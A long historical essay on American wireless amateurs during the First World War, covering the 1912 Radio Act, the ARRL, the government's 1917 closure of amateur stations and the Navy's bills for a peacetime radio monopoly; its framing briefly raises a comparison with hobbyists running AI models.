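# Amateur radio operators' resistance to a permanent Navy monopoly on wireless, 1917–1919, and whether AI hobbyists could do the same

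## Who were the wireless amateurs before the war, and who spoke for them?

Amateur radio in the United States began in the first years of the twentieth century, when people, many of them schoolboys, built stations at home and exchanged messages in Morse code as a hobby. Radio then meant wireless telegraphy, which ships, the Navy and a few commercial companies used to send messages from one point to another. Regular public broadcasting did not yet exist. In April 1917, when the country entered the First World War, the government closed every amateur station. Over the next two years Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, asked Congress to put American radio permanently under the Navy. Amateurs organised against the proposals that threatened them. The main bill failed in January 1919, and by that November amateurs were transmitting again.

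The amateurs' resistance offers a comparison for whether hobbyists who run and modify AI models on their own computers could resist a government that took control of the most capable models. How far the comparison holds depends partly on the equipment and organisation the amateurs had in 1917, and on what the law already let the government do to them.

### Spark stations and interference

Most amateurs transmitted with a spark. An induction coil or transformer produced a high voltage, which charged a condenser (a store of electrical energy, now usually called a capacitor) until a spark jumped the gap between two electrodes. The discharge made current swing rapidly back and forth in the aerial, which radiated a short burst of radio waves. The operator used a key to switch the stream of sparks on and off, making dots and dashes. The receiver had its own aerial, connected to a tuning coil, a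 mineral crystal and a telephone earpiece. The crystal passed current in only one direction, which turned the rapid oscillations into pulses that the earpiece could reproduce. An ordinary set had no amplifier, so the energy that produced the sound came entirely from the distant transmitter.

A simple station cost very little, partly because crystal detectors, which appeared in 1906, did the work of far more expensive receivers. In *Inventing American Broadcasting*, Douglas (1987) describes how amateurs improvised the other parts, using Model T ignition coils, brass balls from an old bedstead for the spark gap, foil-wrapped photographic plates for condensers, and oatmeal boxes to wind tuning coils on. Some stole power from the electric company's lines. The amateurs in her account were mainly white, middle-class boys and young men, and were most numerous in the cities. Women operated stations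 too, as contemporary articles listed in White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* show.

A home-made station that could compete with the professionals cost more, but often no more than a hundred dollars in total, while a government or commercial plant cost thousands. A hundred dollars was still a lot of money for a schoolboy. The cost figures come from ARRL (1965), in which the American Radio Relay League (the League), the national association that amateurs founded in 1914, collected articles on its own past.

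The articles in that collection give different ranges for amateur stations. According to one, operators in the League's 1914 directory claimed 50 to 350 miles for one-kilowatt stations and 10 to 20 miles for stations of 10 to 100 watts. Another puts the average one-kilowatt station at 20 or 30 miles and adds that most owners of small spark coils were glad to reach a friend a couple of blocks away. The lower figures are probably closer to everyday use, since the directory relied on operators' own claims. Ranges grew quickly after early 1915, when Edwin Armstrong, who had been experimenting as a student at Columbia University, made his regenerative circuit public. The circuit amplified weak signals by feeding part of a vacuum tube's output back to its input. By 1917 contacts over hundreds of miles were common.

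Spark stations interfered with one another because a short burst of radio energy spreads over a wide band of wavelengths, and the receivers of the time had only one or two tuned circuits to pick out a station. A strong signal nearby drowned out a weak one from far away, even when the two stations nominally used different wavelengths. If a neighbour was sending, ARRL recalls, "you either listened to him or quit." The crudest transmitters connected the spark directly to the aerial and ground with no tuning, and one Hartford amateur compared several of them at work to a frog pond in April.

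Amateurs and the Navy shared the airwaves, and White traces the complaints back to 1906, when local amateurs troubled the naval station at Newport, Rhode Island. A year later, the authorities could find no legal way to stop an amateur who deliberately disrupted the station at the Washington Navy Yard. Some amateurs gave replies like "Who ever heard of the navy, anyway?" when the Boston naval station objected to interference.

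Amateurs blamed for interference replied that the Navy and the companies should use receivers that could tune, and White agrees that the Navy's primitive equipment caused part of the trouble. Howeth, a retired naval captain, had little patience for unregulated radio, but his *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) records that a House subcommittee heard evidence in 1910 of interference by government and commercial operators as well as by amateurs.

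### What the Radio Act of 1912 did

Until 1912 anyone could put up a transmitter. The Radio Act, which became law on 13 August that year, required a station to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor if its signals crossed a state line or interfered with messages from outside the state (U.S. Congress, 1912). An unlicensed operator risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the apparatus. The person in charge of a station also needed an operator's licence. Listening required no licence, and neither did a transmitter so weak that its effects stayed within one state.

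The fifteenth regulation in section 4 limited private stations that did no commercial business to wavelengths of 200 metres or less (frequencies of 1,500 kilohertz and above) and to one kilowatt of input power. The Secretary could grant exceptions to these general limits. Within five nautical miles of a naval or military station, the power limit was half a kilowatt.

Another regulation limited the breadth of spark signals by capping their "logarithmic decrement", the natural logarithm of the ratio between the height of one swing of the wave and that of the next, at 0.2. Each swing had to keep at least e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent, of the height of the one before. A burst that dies away slowly contains more swings and occupies a narrower band. Congress spared amateur owners any penalty under this rule until the government had tested the transmitter, given written notice of the fault and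 allowed them a chance to correct it.

Scientists of the day thought short waves nearly useless over distance, and amateurs later claimed that commercial and government interests had chosen the 200-metre limit to keep amateurs' signals from getting beyond the back yard (ARRL). White finds this melodramatic, because Gernsback, one of the amateurs' loudest advocates, had proposed the figure himself. In a magazine editorial that February, he suggested that amateurs keep to one kilowatt and to wavelengths up to 200 metres (Gernsback, 1912).

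The objection is fair but incomplete. Hugo Gernsback, a New York publisher and dealer in radio parts, had also asked for every wavelength above 1,000 metres, which Congress did not grant. According to Howeth, the Senate bill would originally have let amateurs use wavelengths up to 300 metres (frequencies down to 1,000 kilohertz). He lists the reduction to 200 metres among changes to the bill, some of which suited the commercial companies. This looks more like a bargain that disadvantaged the amateurs than a plan to abolish them.

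Enforcement was uneven. In April 1916 the Commerce Department printed a letter in which the president of the Atlanta Radio Club admitted that many local amateurs used wavelengths above 200 metres. The Department praised the club's spirit of cooperation. In Texas south of Austin, the government did not issue or renew any amateur licences for a time because of how amateurs there had behaved towards War Department stations.

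The provision that mattered in 1917 was a condition in every licence. Congress allowed the President, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", to close any radio station, have its apparatus removed, or place it under a government department "upon just compensation to the owners". The provision is in section 2 of the Act, although at least one later history cites section 3. The wording leaves some doubt whether owners could claim compensation if the government closed their stations but did not use them. It also does not mention permanent ownership in peacetime, for which the Navy would need a new law.

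### The League and its relay network

An amateur station transmitting with a kilowatt at 200 metres could rarely send a message very far on its own, but a chain of stations could relay it farther. In the spring of 1914 Hiram Percy Maxim, a Hartford engineer known for inventing a firearm silencer, wanted to buy an audion, an early vacuum tube, from an amateur in Springfield, Massachusetts. Springfield was thirty miles north, well within his station's best range of about 100 miles, but he could not reach the amateur there. Another amateur at Windsor Locks, between the two towns, passed the message along.

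ARRL concedes that ships and other amateurs had relayed messages before. Maxim's contribution was to see relaying as a practical reason for amateurs to belong to a national body. On 6 April the Radio Club of Hartford agreed to develop the plan, and Maxim and the club's eighteen-year-old secretary, Clarence Tuska, wrote to every amateur station they could think of. Membership was free, but applicants had to describe their equipment and its performance, and the League appointed only competent operators to run relay stations. It had more than 200 relay stations by August 1914 and listed 600 members the following March. By then it had separated from the Hartford club after a quarrel over money and control and had incorporated.

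Maxim also cultivated officials. Late in 1914 he went to Washington and obtained special licences that let relay stations well away from the coast operate at a wavelength of 425 metres. The League screened the applications and forwarded those it endorsed to the Department of Commerce. This gave the League, which had almost no money, a small part in administering the law and a working relationship with the department that licensed amateurs.

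Communication with distant members remained difficult, and in December 1915 Maxim and Tuska started a magazine, *QST*, at their own expense. Membership rose from 635 to 961 in about six weeks. In February 1916 Maxim proposed six trunk lines, three east to west and three north to south, with regular drills to keep operators in practice. By the end of that year the main lines linked more than 150 cities.

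Static closed the network's central lines in summer and broke up the first attempt at a coast-to-coast relay on 4 January 1917. ARRL dates the first success to 27 January; White mentions no relay on that day and counts 6 February as the second attempt and the first to succeed. Both agree that a message went from the East Coast to the West on 6 February. The reply came back within an hour and twenty minutes of the start. On 28 February leading amateurs began a series of meetings in New York, where they wrote a constitution, elected twelve directors and four officers, and opened membership to anyone interested in radio.

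### The rivals

The Radio League of America, which Gernsback announced in December 1915, also claimed to represent amateurs, and it organised a relay that sent a message across the country before the ARRL did. The relay began in Iowa on Washington's Birthday, 22 February 1916. White reports that the message reached the President and 37 governors, while the ARRL counts deliveries in 34 states and the District of Columbia.

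The League and other associations cooperated in that relay, and Maxim himself took part. Ten months later, while promoting the League's own transcontinental attempt, he wrote in *QST* that he had heard only rumours of an earlier one. In February 1917 *QST* warned members that working with other relay organisations could lead to chaos and the loss of every amateur licence. William Kirwan, who ran the Radio League's relays, dismissed his critics as "struggling nonentities" and threatened to start a competing organisation.

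Some of this had a commercial motive. Gernsback's Electro Importing Company had sold complete radio outfits to hobbyists since 1905, and he used his magazines to recruit for his associations. The Radio League belonged to one of these magazines, *The Electrical Experimenter*, which refused advertising for *QST* as a competitor. Every new amateur was a possible customer and subscriber, so Gernsback had equally strong reasons to defend amateurs in Washington and to exaggerate their number. Howeth notes that equipment makers likewise backed the amateurs against regulation in 1910 because they feared losing a profitable trade. The American Radio Relay League had no manufacturer behind it, although its officers privately owned its magazine, *QST*.

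The National Amateur Wireless Association had a much larger patron, the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi). *The Wireless Age*, a magazine affiliated with the company, launched the association in the autumn of 1915, with Guglielmo Marconi as nominal president and the magazine's editor, J. Andrew White, as acting president. American Marconi dominated commercial radio in the United States. It had taken over its chief competitor in 1912, gaining about 400 ship installations and seventy shore stations by Douglas's figures. Any plan for a government monopoly threatened that business directly. In public, however, the association promoted military preparedness and urged boys to drill and train as signallers. Daniels himself sent a letter of endorsement, which the magazine printed in January 1916.

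Local clubs had been defending amateurs for longer than any of these. The Radio Club of America, which New York boys founded in 1909 as the Junior Wireless Club, and the Wireless Association of Pennsylvania both opposed the restrictive bills that came before Congress in the years up to 1911. ARRL admits that the amateurs blocked those bills with help from the Marconi company, which had its own reasons for opposing them. According to Howeth, the Pennsylvania association was the only amateur organisation represented at the Senate hearing on what became the 1912 Act. Its spokesman, Charles H. Stewart, asked for minor changes and promised to support any necessary controls. Stewart later became a vice-president of the League and appeared before Congress again in 1917.

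### How many amateurs were there?

Each spokesman's influence in Washington depended partly on how many amateurs he represented, and the figures varied widely. The League had some 3,000 to 4,000 members in 1917. Gernsback claimed 21,309 for the Radio League of America, which charged nothing to join, and elsewhere spoke of more than 300,000 young men interested in wireless. In 1912 he had headed a letter to the *New York Times* "400,000 Wireless Amateurs".

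The official figure is far smaller. Amateurs had 6,089 licensed transmitters when the Navy closed their stations in April 1917, according to the Bureau of Navigation's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation to the Secretary of Commerce* (1917). If every League member had owned one, members would have had between half and two-thirds of the total. Their real share was probably lower, since by then the League admitted people with no station.

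Gernsback's figures cannot be counts of licensed amateurs. The Bureau of Navigation issued 13,581 amateur operator licences in the five fiscal years to June 1917, and that total counts anyone who took out more than one licence more than once. Even if every licensed amateur had joined the Radio League, over a third of its claimed members would have had no amateur licence. An earlier Gernsback association, which was free to join, had claimed 10,000 members when, by ARRL's estimate, the country had about 600 active transmitters, excluding small spark coils.

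The official count misses some amateurs. Other amateurs counted anyone who owned a receiver as one of them, and the law did not require owners to register receivers. *QST* also complained of hundreds of boys with spark coils, most of them unlicensed. The number of people who dabbled in wireless could therefore plausibly have been several times the official 6,089, but nothing in the licence records supports a figure of 300,000.

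Licensing also gave the government the names and locations of the amateurs with working transmitters. The Bureau of Navigation reported that when the Army and Navy needed radio operators in the spring of 1917, the station lists made it possible to reach practically every available amateur in the country quickly.

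## How did the government shut down amateur radio in 1917?

### From the declaration of war to the closing letter

The Navy had silenced some amateurs before 1917. After war began in Europe in August 1914, it enforced the government's rules against unneutral messages. Howeth records that it stopped all amateur transmission in one naval district for a time, to teach station owners to send as little as possible. He does not name the district, but it was probably the one that included San Francisco. Walter Maynes, who led an amateur club there, complained in a letter to *The Electrical Experimenter* (1915) that a rear admiral had forbidden amateurs in California and nearby states to send or receive since the war began. His club was circulating petitions against the ban.

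On 30 March 1917, a week before the United States entered the war, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels told Congress that private stations were a serious menace to the country's neutrality (*Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, 1917). He asked for the closure of all stations that could interfere with military communications or endanger the nation. He also wanted powers that would last into peacetime, but the 1912 Act already allowed the government to close stations in wartime.

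Congress declared war on 6 April, and President Woodrow Wilson used his power over radio stations the same day. In *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), he directed the government to take over the stations that the Navy needed and to exclude everyone else from using them. He wrote that all other stations "may be closed" and left Navy Secretary Daniels to take whatever action seemed necessary. Daniels could therefore decide whether to close amateur stations, and he had asked for their closure a week earlier.

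White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)* dates the halt in private radio to the next day, 7 April. In a lecture, *The United States Naval Communication Service*, the Navy's acting director of communications, Bryant (1919), said the Navy took over and ran 59 commercial stations. It did not need the amateur stations and closed them all. RF Cafe, a radio website, dates Wilson's second order on taking over and closing stations to 30 April, by which time officials had been closing amateur stations for three weeks.

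The government sent every licensed amateur a letter, which *QST*'s *War!* (1917) printed in full. It came on the stationery of the Commerce Department's radio inspector, but a Navy lieutenant signed it. This made practical sense because Commerce kept the licence records and the Navy had the President's authority. The letter ordered amateurs to lower all aerial wires to the ground immediately, disconnect their sending and receiving apparatus from the aerial and the ground connection, and make it inoperative in every other way. The order would stand until the government revoked it.

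Amateurs also had to report compliance on an enclosed form. Anyone who failed to return it promptly could expect "a rigid investigation". By checking the forms against the licence list, the Navy could identify the owners who had not answered and concentrate on them.

On 16 April the Navy announced stricter requirements. It suspended all licences for stations on shore for the rest of the war. To count as closed, a station now had to have its aerial taken down, coiled and sealed, and its apparatus taken apart and packed away. The government would confiscate the equipment of owners who did not comply, and anyone who kept operating would be suspected of being an enemy alien.

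### The ban on listening

An ordinary receiver could not interfere with the Navy's signals. Neither Wilson's order nor the letter explained why amateurs had to stop listening as well as sending.

Amateurs heard that they were barred from listening because they might overhear the Navy. *QST* replied in September 1917 that the Navy sent anything important in code and that German spies were presumably listening anyway, so letting loyal Americans listen too could do no harm. It wanted the government to use amateurs to search for secret transmitters. Gernsback (1917) had made much the same case in *War and the Radio Amateur*, just before the declaration of war. He wrote that spies in England and France had escaped detection by hiding their transmitters in touring cars, so closing fixed stations would not stop them, but thousands of amateurs listening in the cities might. He nevertheless promised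 not to protest if the government decided otherwise.

The Navy had a better reason for secrecy than *QST* acknowledged. Bryant explains that the Navy believed submarines could track merchant ships by their signals, so it told the ships to stay silent except in emergencies and radioed their orders from shore. The orders were in code, but a listener who copied enough of them would have material for breaking the code. A complete ban also made hidden receivers easier to recognise, because no private person had a lawful reason to keep an aerial up.

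The legal basis for closing receivers was less clear than the basis for closing transmitters. The President could close stations under a condition of their licences, but people who only listened did not need a licence. The officer who signed the letter cited the 1912 Act and all the President's other authority, but did not say what that other authority was.

The ban also covered experiments. In July *QST* had encouraged amateurs to improve their transmitters by connecting them to a "phantom aerial", a circuit that behaves electrically like an aerial but does not radiate. A Navy officer wrote to Tuska in August that the order allowed "no radio telegraphic experiments at all", and *QST* withheld an article on the subject. Amateurs could keep telegraph keys and headphones, which had other uses, but they could not use a condenser or a detector. The magazine called the situation undemocratic but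 advised its readers to obey.

### Sealing and searching

"How the Government Seals Radio Apparatus," a 1917 article in *The Electrical Experimenter*, shows how inspectors disabled a transmitter. They short-circuited the spark gap by wrapping heavy wire around both sides of it, and joined the ends of the wire with red wax bearing the Great Seal of the United States. Anyone who broke the seal risked prison.

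An amateur in Buffalo, New York, described the closures there in *QST* for July 1917. On 9 April the government's radio censor for the district, M. B. West, passed on the order to disconnect all apparatus. The same day the state governor telegraphed the county sheriff to dismantle every station in the county, and the sheriff sent out his sixty deputies with written orders to search. By 17 April the authorities had dismantled 300 stations in and around the city, and the police reported another 21. Officials also set up a receiver in the Federal Building to catch anyone still transmitting. Three operators tested their sparks each night that week, but they gave no call signs and nobody could locate them. West was an amateur who had helped to organise the League's trunk lines, according to *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history by an amateur who signs as W2PA.

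In Baltimore, the local club, the Baltimore Radio Association, did much of the work of closing stations. It offered its help as soon as newspapers predicted the closure, and the radio inspector asked members to report anyone who had only a receiver or whose station was unlicensed and missing from his records. Newspapers had put the number of stations in the city at 80, but with the club's help inspectors closed more than 235. Members found sets that their owners had not used for years in attics and cellars, and club officers drove the sealing parties in their own cars, including at night and on Sundays.

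The club, plainly proud of its record, reported in *QST* that no owner had opposed the work. It added that stations near Philadelphia were still operating and that nobody had yet sealed any in Washington. Even allowing for local rivalry, the closure was uneven in its first weeks.

Some officials went further than the orders. The city manager of San Jose, California, announced that keeping a wireless station was treason, and that blaming boys for operating it would not excuse the owner (San Jose Evening News, *Treason to Possess Wireless Stations*, 1917, front page). In Philadelphia, neighbours reported James Nassau, who had packed his set away and was teaching friends Morse code on a buzzer. A special officer called at nine in the evening and returned at half past eleven with a colleague and two Secret Service men. One of the men asked how far the buzzer could send, although it had no aerial.

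Fear of spies prompted such visits, though it was better founded for large commercial stations than for amateurs. The German-owned station at Sayville, Long Island, could communicate directly with Germany. Charles Apgar, an amateur in New Jersey, recorded its signals on wax cylinders and gave the government evidence that it was breaking the neutrality rules. The Navy took the station over in July 1915. Daniels was most worried about high-power stations under foreign influence, as he wrote in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter he never sent.

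People across the country had also reported secret stations before 1917, but Howeth records that investigators found none. White judges much of the fear baseless, but gives one example of a legitimate concern, the case of Max Wax, a German citizen whose story appeared in *The Electrical Experimenter*'s *Remarkable Radio Outfit Built By German Spy* (1917). Police had seized a small black box from Wax that proved to be a receiver, reportedly able to pick up Berlin. Such stories probably made it harder for amateurs to argue that listening was harmless.

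### Hidden stations

Some amateurs defied the order. *Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) describes young men who kept transmitting to one another under invented call letters. Their aerials were disused telephone wires, chicken netting, and clothes lines made of wire instead of rope. The Navy looked for them with radio compasses, receivers that showed the direction a signal came from. Operators at three places each took a bearing, and the lines usually crossed within a mile of the transmitter. Investigators then drove there and searched for suspicious wires. They confiscated the equipment, frightened the owner and publicised the case in the newspapers. Boucheron mentions no prosecutions.

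Boucheron makes detecting transmitters sound quick. But Bryant said that October that the Navy had found unlawful radio users "exceedingly difficult to locate" and had developed its radio compass system partly for that reason. Boucheron's account therefore fits the end of the war better than the beginning, when the Buffalo authorities could hear three illegal stations but couldn't find them.

Investigators had no signal to trace when an amateur only listened. In the Bronx, two young engineers hid fine enamelled wire under the cornices of two apartment houses and kept a log of stations in France, Germany and Italy. The authorities found out only because an electrician repairing the building's bells happened to touch the wire. Boucheron thought the two might have been sent to an internment camp if they had not proved their citizenship and loyalty.

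Boucheron says that very few amateurs disobeyed. That is credible for transmitters, because officials could use the licence list to look for them, and a good outdoor aerial was visible from the street. It is less certain for receivers, because nobody could count the listeners whom investigators never found. The list and the view from the street were little help in finding an unregistered receiver in an attic, which is why the Baltimore inspector turned to the club.

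The League offered the same help throughout the country. Maxim and Arthur Hebert, the League's general manager, had already presented the government with a resolution proposing an inspection system in which members would report on every station operating in their districts and help eliminate secret ones. Neither the League nor Gernsback encouraged anyone to resist, so the Navy could draw on the amateurs' own organisations to enforce the closure.

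### War service

The Navy had only 1,031 radio operators at the start of 1917, by Bryant's count, and amateurs were the obvious recruits. The Navy had begun organising them by district in 1916, and early in 1917 it created Class 4, a new branch of its reserve for citizens who could pass a medical examination and handle ten words of Morse a minute. Members could leave whenever they liked in peacetime but had to serve in war.

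In July the League began a campaign to find 2,000 operators, and *QST* printed a cut-out enrolment form. Pay ran from about $32 a month for the lowest grade to $72 for a chief electrician, plus uniform and keep. The Navy trained recruits at Harvard University and at its yards in Brooklyn and at Mare Island, California. The editors told readers that the course was the best chance many of them would ever have of an engineering education. The League's manager for the central states reported that nearly every operator on his three western trunk lines had enlisted or failed the medical. A Mrs Candler, who ran a relay station at St. Mary's, Ohio, had also enlisted and was waiting for a posting.

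One later estimate is that nearly 4,000 amateurs served, or about two for every three licensed stations, but the Navy soon needed more operators than the hobby could supply. Bryant said the Navy had to train most of its radio men itself because it and the Army had quickly absorbed the amateurs. The Harvard school grew from 350 students in June 1917 to 3,400 at the armistice in November 1918, and about 7,000 operators completed their training.

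Some amateurs became teachers or engineers. Robert Leary of Buffalo taught at a naval radio school. Tuska became a lieutenant in the Army Signal Corps and set up a radio school at an airfield near Houston, according to ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I* (2017). An Idaho amateur left others in charge of his ranch and went to work for a radio manufacturer in Massachusetts. A. Hoyt Taylor, a professor who had run his own station, became a district communication superintendent on the Great Lakes, the same kind of post held by the lieutenant who had signed the closing letter. Walter Maynes, apparently the man who had protested against the San Francisco ban, was listening to Hawaii and Japan for the Navy by the summer of 1917.

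Not everyone enjoyed serving. White contrasts the eager letters that *QST* printed in 1917 with Irving Vermilya's account of his two years in the Navy, which the magazine published in December 1919 as "S.O.L.", slang for being out of luck.

### The League and *QST* during the war

Enlistment left the League short of people. Its younger officers were of military age, and in June 1917 *QST* printed an appeal for someone "with a more or less defective anatomy" to help produce the magazine when Tuska left. By July, subscriptions, renewals and newsstand sales had fallen. With few advertisers left, the magazine shrank from 100 pages in April to 44 in August (*Shut Down and Called Up*).

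Some local clubs managed better. The Baltimore association kept meeting, monthly instead of every two weeks, to hear lectures on equipment its members could not use. The League had fewer alternatives, because it mainly relayed messages and its members lived too far apart to meet.

The September 1917 issue of *QST* was the last for nineteen months. In it, the editors gave no hint that they were about to stop, and they still predicted that amateurs with naval training would return to run the hobby after the war. Without the magazine, the League had no regular way to reach distant members. Hebert handled the remaining business from his home in Nutley, New Jersey, according to ARRL. Licences and memberships lapsed, and early in 1919 the League had $33 in its treasury.

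## What did the Navy ask Congress for?

The closure of April 1917 rested on wartime powers that would expire when peace came, but Daniels wanted permanent control. He had begun asking for it more than three months before the United States entered the war. Between January 1917 and January 1919, three bills before the House of Representatives would have extended government control of radio into peacetime.

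### The 1917 Alexander bill

A committee of officials from several government departments drafted the first bill. On 21 November 1916 the Department of Commerce called the radio companies together to discuss it, and American Marconi objected to most of it. Howeth records that the draft still went to the House almost unchanged. Joshua Alexander of Missouri, who chaired the Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries, introduced it as H.R. 19350.

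The draft left licensing with the Secretary of Commerce and let private radio continue, but it put private companies at a disadvantage. Government stations could accept paid messages from the public. The Secretary could fix the companies' rates but not the Navy's. If the owner of a coastal station (one that exchanged messages with ships) wanted to sell, the Navy could buy it at a "reasonable valuation".

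Another section barred commercial stations from frequencies that Howeth gives as 75 to 1,500, apparently in kilohertz, which correspond to wavelengths of 200 to 4,000 metres. The companies would have kept a limited number of frequencies for ship-to-shore work and the very long waves that transoceanic stations used.

The bill also denied a licence to any company if foreigners owned a third of its stock or if any of its officers was foreign. American Marconi's vice-president, Guglielmo Marconi, was Italian. John Griggs, the company's president and a former US attorney general, told Alexander's committee that his company must be "the bull's eye at which they were shooting". The company's staff magazine, *Marconi Service News* (1917), printed extracts from his testimony.

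None of the clauses that Howeth describes names amateurs, but several would have affected them. The Secretary could refuse a licence for a new station if he thought it would seriously interfere with a nearby government or commercial station, and could decide before anyone built a station whether its apparatus would qualify. The President could close any station at his discretion, whereas the 1912 Act allowed this only in war, public peril or disaster. But the purchase clause covered only coastal stations, and the range closed to commercial stations ended at 200 metres, where the amateurs' wavelengths began.

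Daniels wanted much more than the bill contained. In a letter of 26 December 1916, he described the bill's purpose as removing the companies from ship-to-shore business. He recommended that the government buy every commercial station in the United States, Alaska, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and Swan Island within two years and license no new ones for commercial use. He argued that radio had to be in government hands before the first hint of hostilities.

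In theory, the bill let an owner refuse to sell. Griggs claimed that two naval officers, Commander Todd and Captain Bullard, had admitted at the hearings that the purpose was to coerce his company into giving up its coastal stations. He expected that after five years of competition from the Navy, the company would be glad to sell.

The published record, *Radio communication, hearings on H. R. 19350, to regulate radio communication* (1917), covers 11 to 26 January. About a week later the United States broke off relations with Germany. Officials turned to other business, and the bill never left committee.

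### The Padgett bill

On 9 April 1917, three days after the declaration of war, Lemuel Padgett of Tennessee, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 2753, which would have turned all radio over to the Navy.

In his statement to Congress of 30 March, Daniels asked for power to operate every station of possible military value, to close any other that could interfere with military communications, and to buy stations. He would have exempted from purchase the stations that private interests needed to develop radio, to train operators, or for emergencies where no other rapid communication existed. He wrote that the power to act when war broke out was "not sufficient".

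These exceptions offered amateurs little. An amateur could claim to be developing radio or training as an operator, but the exceptions only protected stations from purchase, not closure. The Navy had no wish to buy amateurs' equipment, but it might well want to close their stations, and Daniels asked for authority over any station that could interfere "in any way".

By the time Padgett introduced the bill, Wilson's order of 6 April had already given the Navy the stations it needed. Douglas mentions a 1917 bill, probably this one, that would have given the Navy money to buy private stations. The committee declined to send it to the House because the Navy already had complete control for the duration of the war.

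### How the Navy bought the coastal stations

Daniels bought stations anyway, starting with those of the Federal Telegraph Company of California, whose arc transmitters were the Navy's standard equipment for long distances. An arc transmitter produced a continuous wave instead of the separate bursts of a spark transmitter. Lieutenant Commander George Sweet, who headed the shore section of the Navy's radio division, learned that American Marconi had offered $1.6 million for Federal's patents and property. He urged Daniels to make a comparable offer, and the Navy bought the patents and property on 15 May 1918.

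Six months later, according to Douglas, the Navy paid American Marconi $1.4 million for its low-power stations on ships and on shore. The company announced in *Marconi Service News* (1919) that it had sold the government all its small coastal stations and the apparatus on some 300 ships already under government control. According to Howeth, naval officials had persuaded the Shipping Board, the agency in charge of wartime merchant shipping, to buy the ship sets, so it is unclear from these accounts how much of the price the Navy itself paid.

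American Marconi had changed its mind about these stations. In January 1917 Griggs had called them indispensable. The company leased its apparatus to shipowners, and the coastal stations served as depots where a ship could get spare parts, repairs or a replacement operator. By the end of 1918 the company had decided to sell apparatus as well as lease it, and its vice-president and general manager, Edward Nally, announced that it no longer needed the small stations.

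Nally praised Daniels for being fair about the price. He added that the government now had no reason to seek the company's high-power stations, which competed with the cables to carry messages across the oceans and were by far the most important part of its business. He seems to have hoped that giving up the coastal trade would protect the transoceanic one.

Daniels took the money from the Navy's general appropriations, and congressmen attacked him for it that December. The Navy could keep the stations it bought, but it would have to return any it had merely taken over. The purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918), and left only sixteen commercial shore stations that the Navy did not own. Douglas says American Marconi owned all sixteen. But the Herald lists only four Marconi stations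 that the Navy had not bought, all of them high-power, so most of the sixteen probably had other owners.

### The 1918 Alexander bill

The Navy owned the coastal stations, but it needed a law to secure a permanent monopoly. Without one, Howeth points out, American Marconi could have built new coastal stations and leased equipment to ships again once the wartime powers ended.

Alexander's second bill, H.R. 13159 (Senate companion S. 5038), would have made government ownership of all commercial shore stations permanent and put the Navy in control of them. The Navy would have bought the remaining sixteen stations, paying their owners "just compensation." Daniels and Wilson endorsed the bill.

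Alexander must have introduced the bill either by 21 November 1918 or in the first days of the session that opened on 2 December, since his committee began hearings on 12 December. Douglas gives the date as 24 November, but that was a Sunday during the recess between those sessions. He may have meant 21 November, though this is a guess. The House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Hearings before the Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries* (1919) fill 476 pages and cover five days, the last of them 19 December.

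During the hearings Todd, now the director of naval communications, offered an amendment intended to appease amateurs, so the bill as introduced evidently did not protect them to their satisfaction.

| | 1917 Alexander bill | Padgett bill | 1918 Alexander bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 19350 | H.R. 2753 | H.R. 13159 (Senate: S. 5038) |
| Date | Hearings 11–26 January 1917 | Introduced 9 April 1917 | Hearings 12–19 December 1918 |
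| Sponsor | Joshua Alexander, Merchant Marine and Fisheries | Lemuel Padgett, Naval Affairs | Joshua Alexander |
| Private companies | Navy competes with them and may buy coastal stations from willing owners; limits on foreign ownership | Navy takes over all radio | Navy owns all commercial shore stations permanently |
| Amateurs | Subject to wider powers to refuse licences and close stations | Within a transfer of all radio to the Navy | Navy offers an amendment to appease them |
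| Result | Never left committee | Not passed | Tabled 16 January 1919 |

### Did interference make radio a natural monopoly?

Most of Daniels's case for these bills concerned the companies. Amateurs earned nothing from radio and had no foreign shareholders, so only his arguments about interference and censorship gave any reason to restrict them.

Daniels made the interference argument most fully in the letter to Wilson that he drafted in March 1917 but never sent. A transmitter radiates energy in all directions, and only a limited number of messages can pass through one area at a time. Nobody can own a piece of the medium that carries them. He concluded that "unless somebody controls the means of transmission, nobody can succeed in it". He argued that control had to be absolute, which meant a monopoly, and that only the government could obtain and maintain one. He thought this held regardless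 of what one believed about government ownership of other industries.

Nally had answered part of this in November 1916. He complained that the officials who drafted the bill wanted to solve interference by limiting stations and frequencies, when they should have been paying for research into its causes. Two years later he believed he had the research to prove his point, and announced that Roy Weagant, American Marconi's chief engineer, had invented a receiving system that overcame static and eliminated interference, even from nearby stations. This was company publicity, and Weagant's system did not eliminate interference. Nally was right, though, that the limit on the number of messages depended on the equipment. Continuous-wave transmitters, which the Navy itself was adopting, used a narrower band of frequencies than spark transmitters and so left room for more stations.

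Daniels's argument also has a flaw that does not depend on better equipment. If stations drown one another out, somebody has to decide who may use which wavelength, at what power and where, but that body does not have to own the transmitters. Under the 1912 Act, Congress and the Secretary of Commerce already set limits, and private owners operated within them. Griggs told the committee that the Act was adequate as administered. He was defending his company's business, and the amateurs' record of ignoring the 200-metre limit shows that enforcement was weak. But weak enforcement is a reason to hire more inspectors, and it does not show that the Navy had to send every message.

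### Had private radio failed as a business?

Daniels said in 1918 that no private radio company had earned an adequate return, and that most had made money only by selling stock. He blamed signal interference and argued that radio could be profitable only as a complete monopoly.

Griggs and Nally replied on 17 December with figures for American Marconi's profits from 1914 to 1917. They added that the company's 23,000 stockholders had carried the risk of developing radio for sixteen years and received only two dividends. Now, they said, Congress was proposing to confiscate the business just as success was in sight. The appeal was strong, but it conceded much of what Daniels had said. Griggs had told the same committee in January 1917 that the ship-to-shore business and the factory together were making only "a trifling profit".

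Daniels's explanation for the poor returns is harder to accept. American Marconi had come close to a private monopoly of commercial work by 1912 and still earned little. The Navy had been handling commercial messages since that year. Nally had warned in 1916 that the Navy could undercut the companies and drive them out, because nobody would regulate its rates. If the Navy could do that, it would be partly responsible for the low profits, and they would be poor evidence that private radio could not work.

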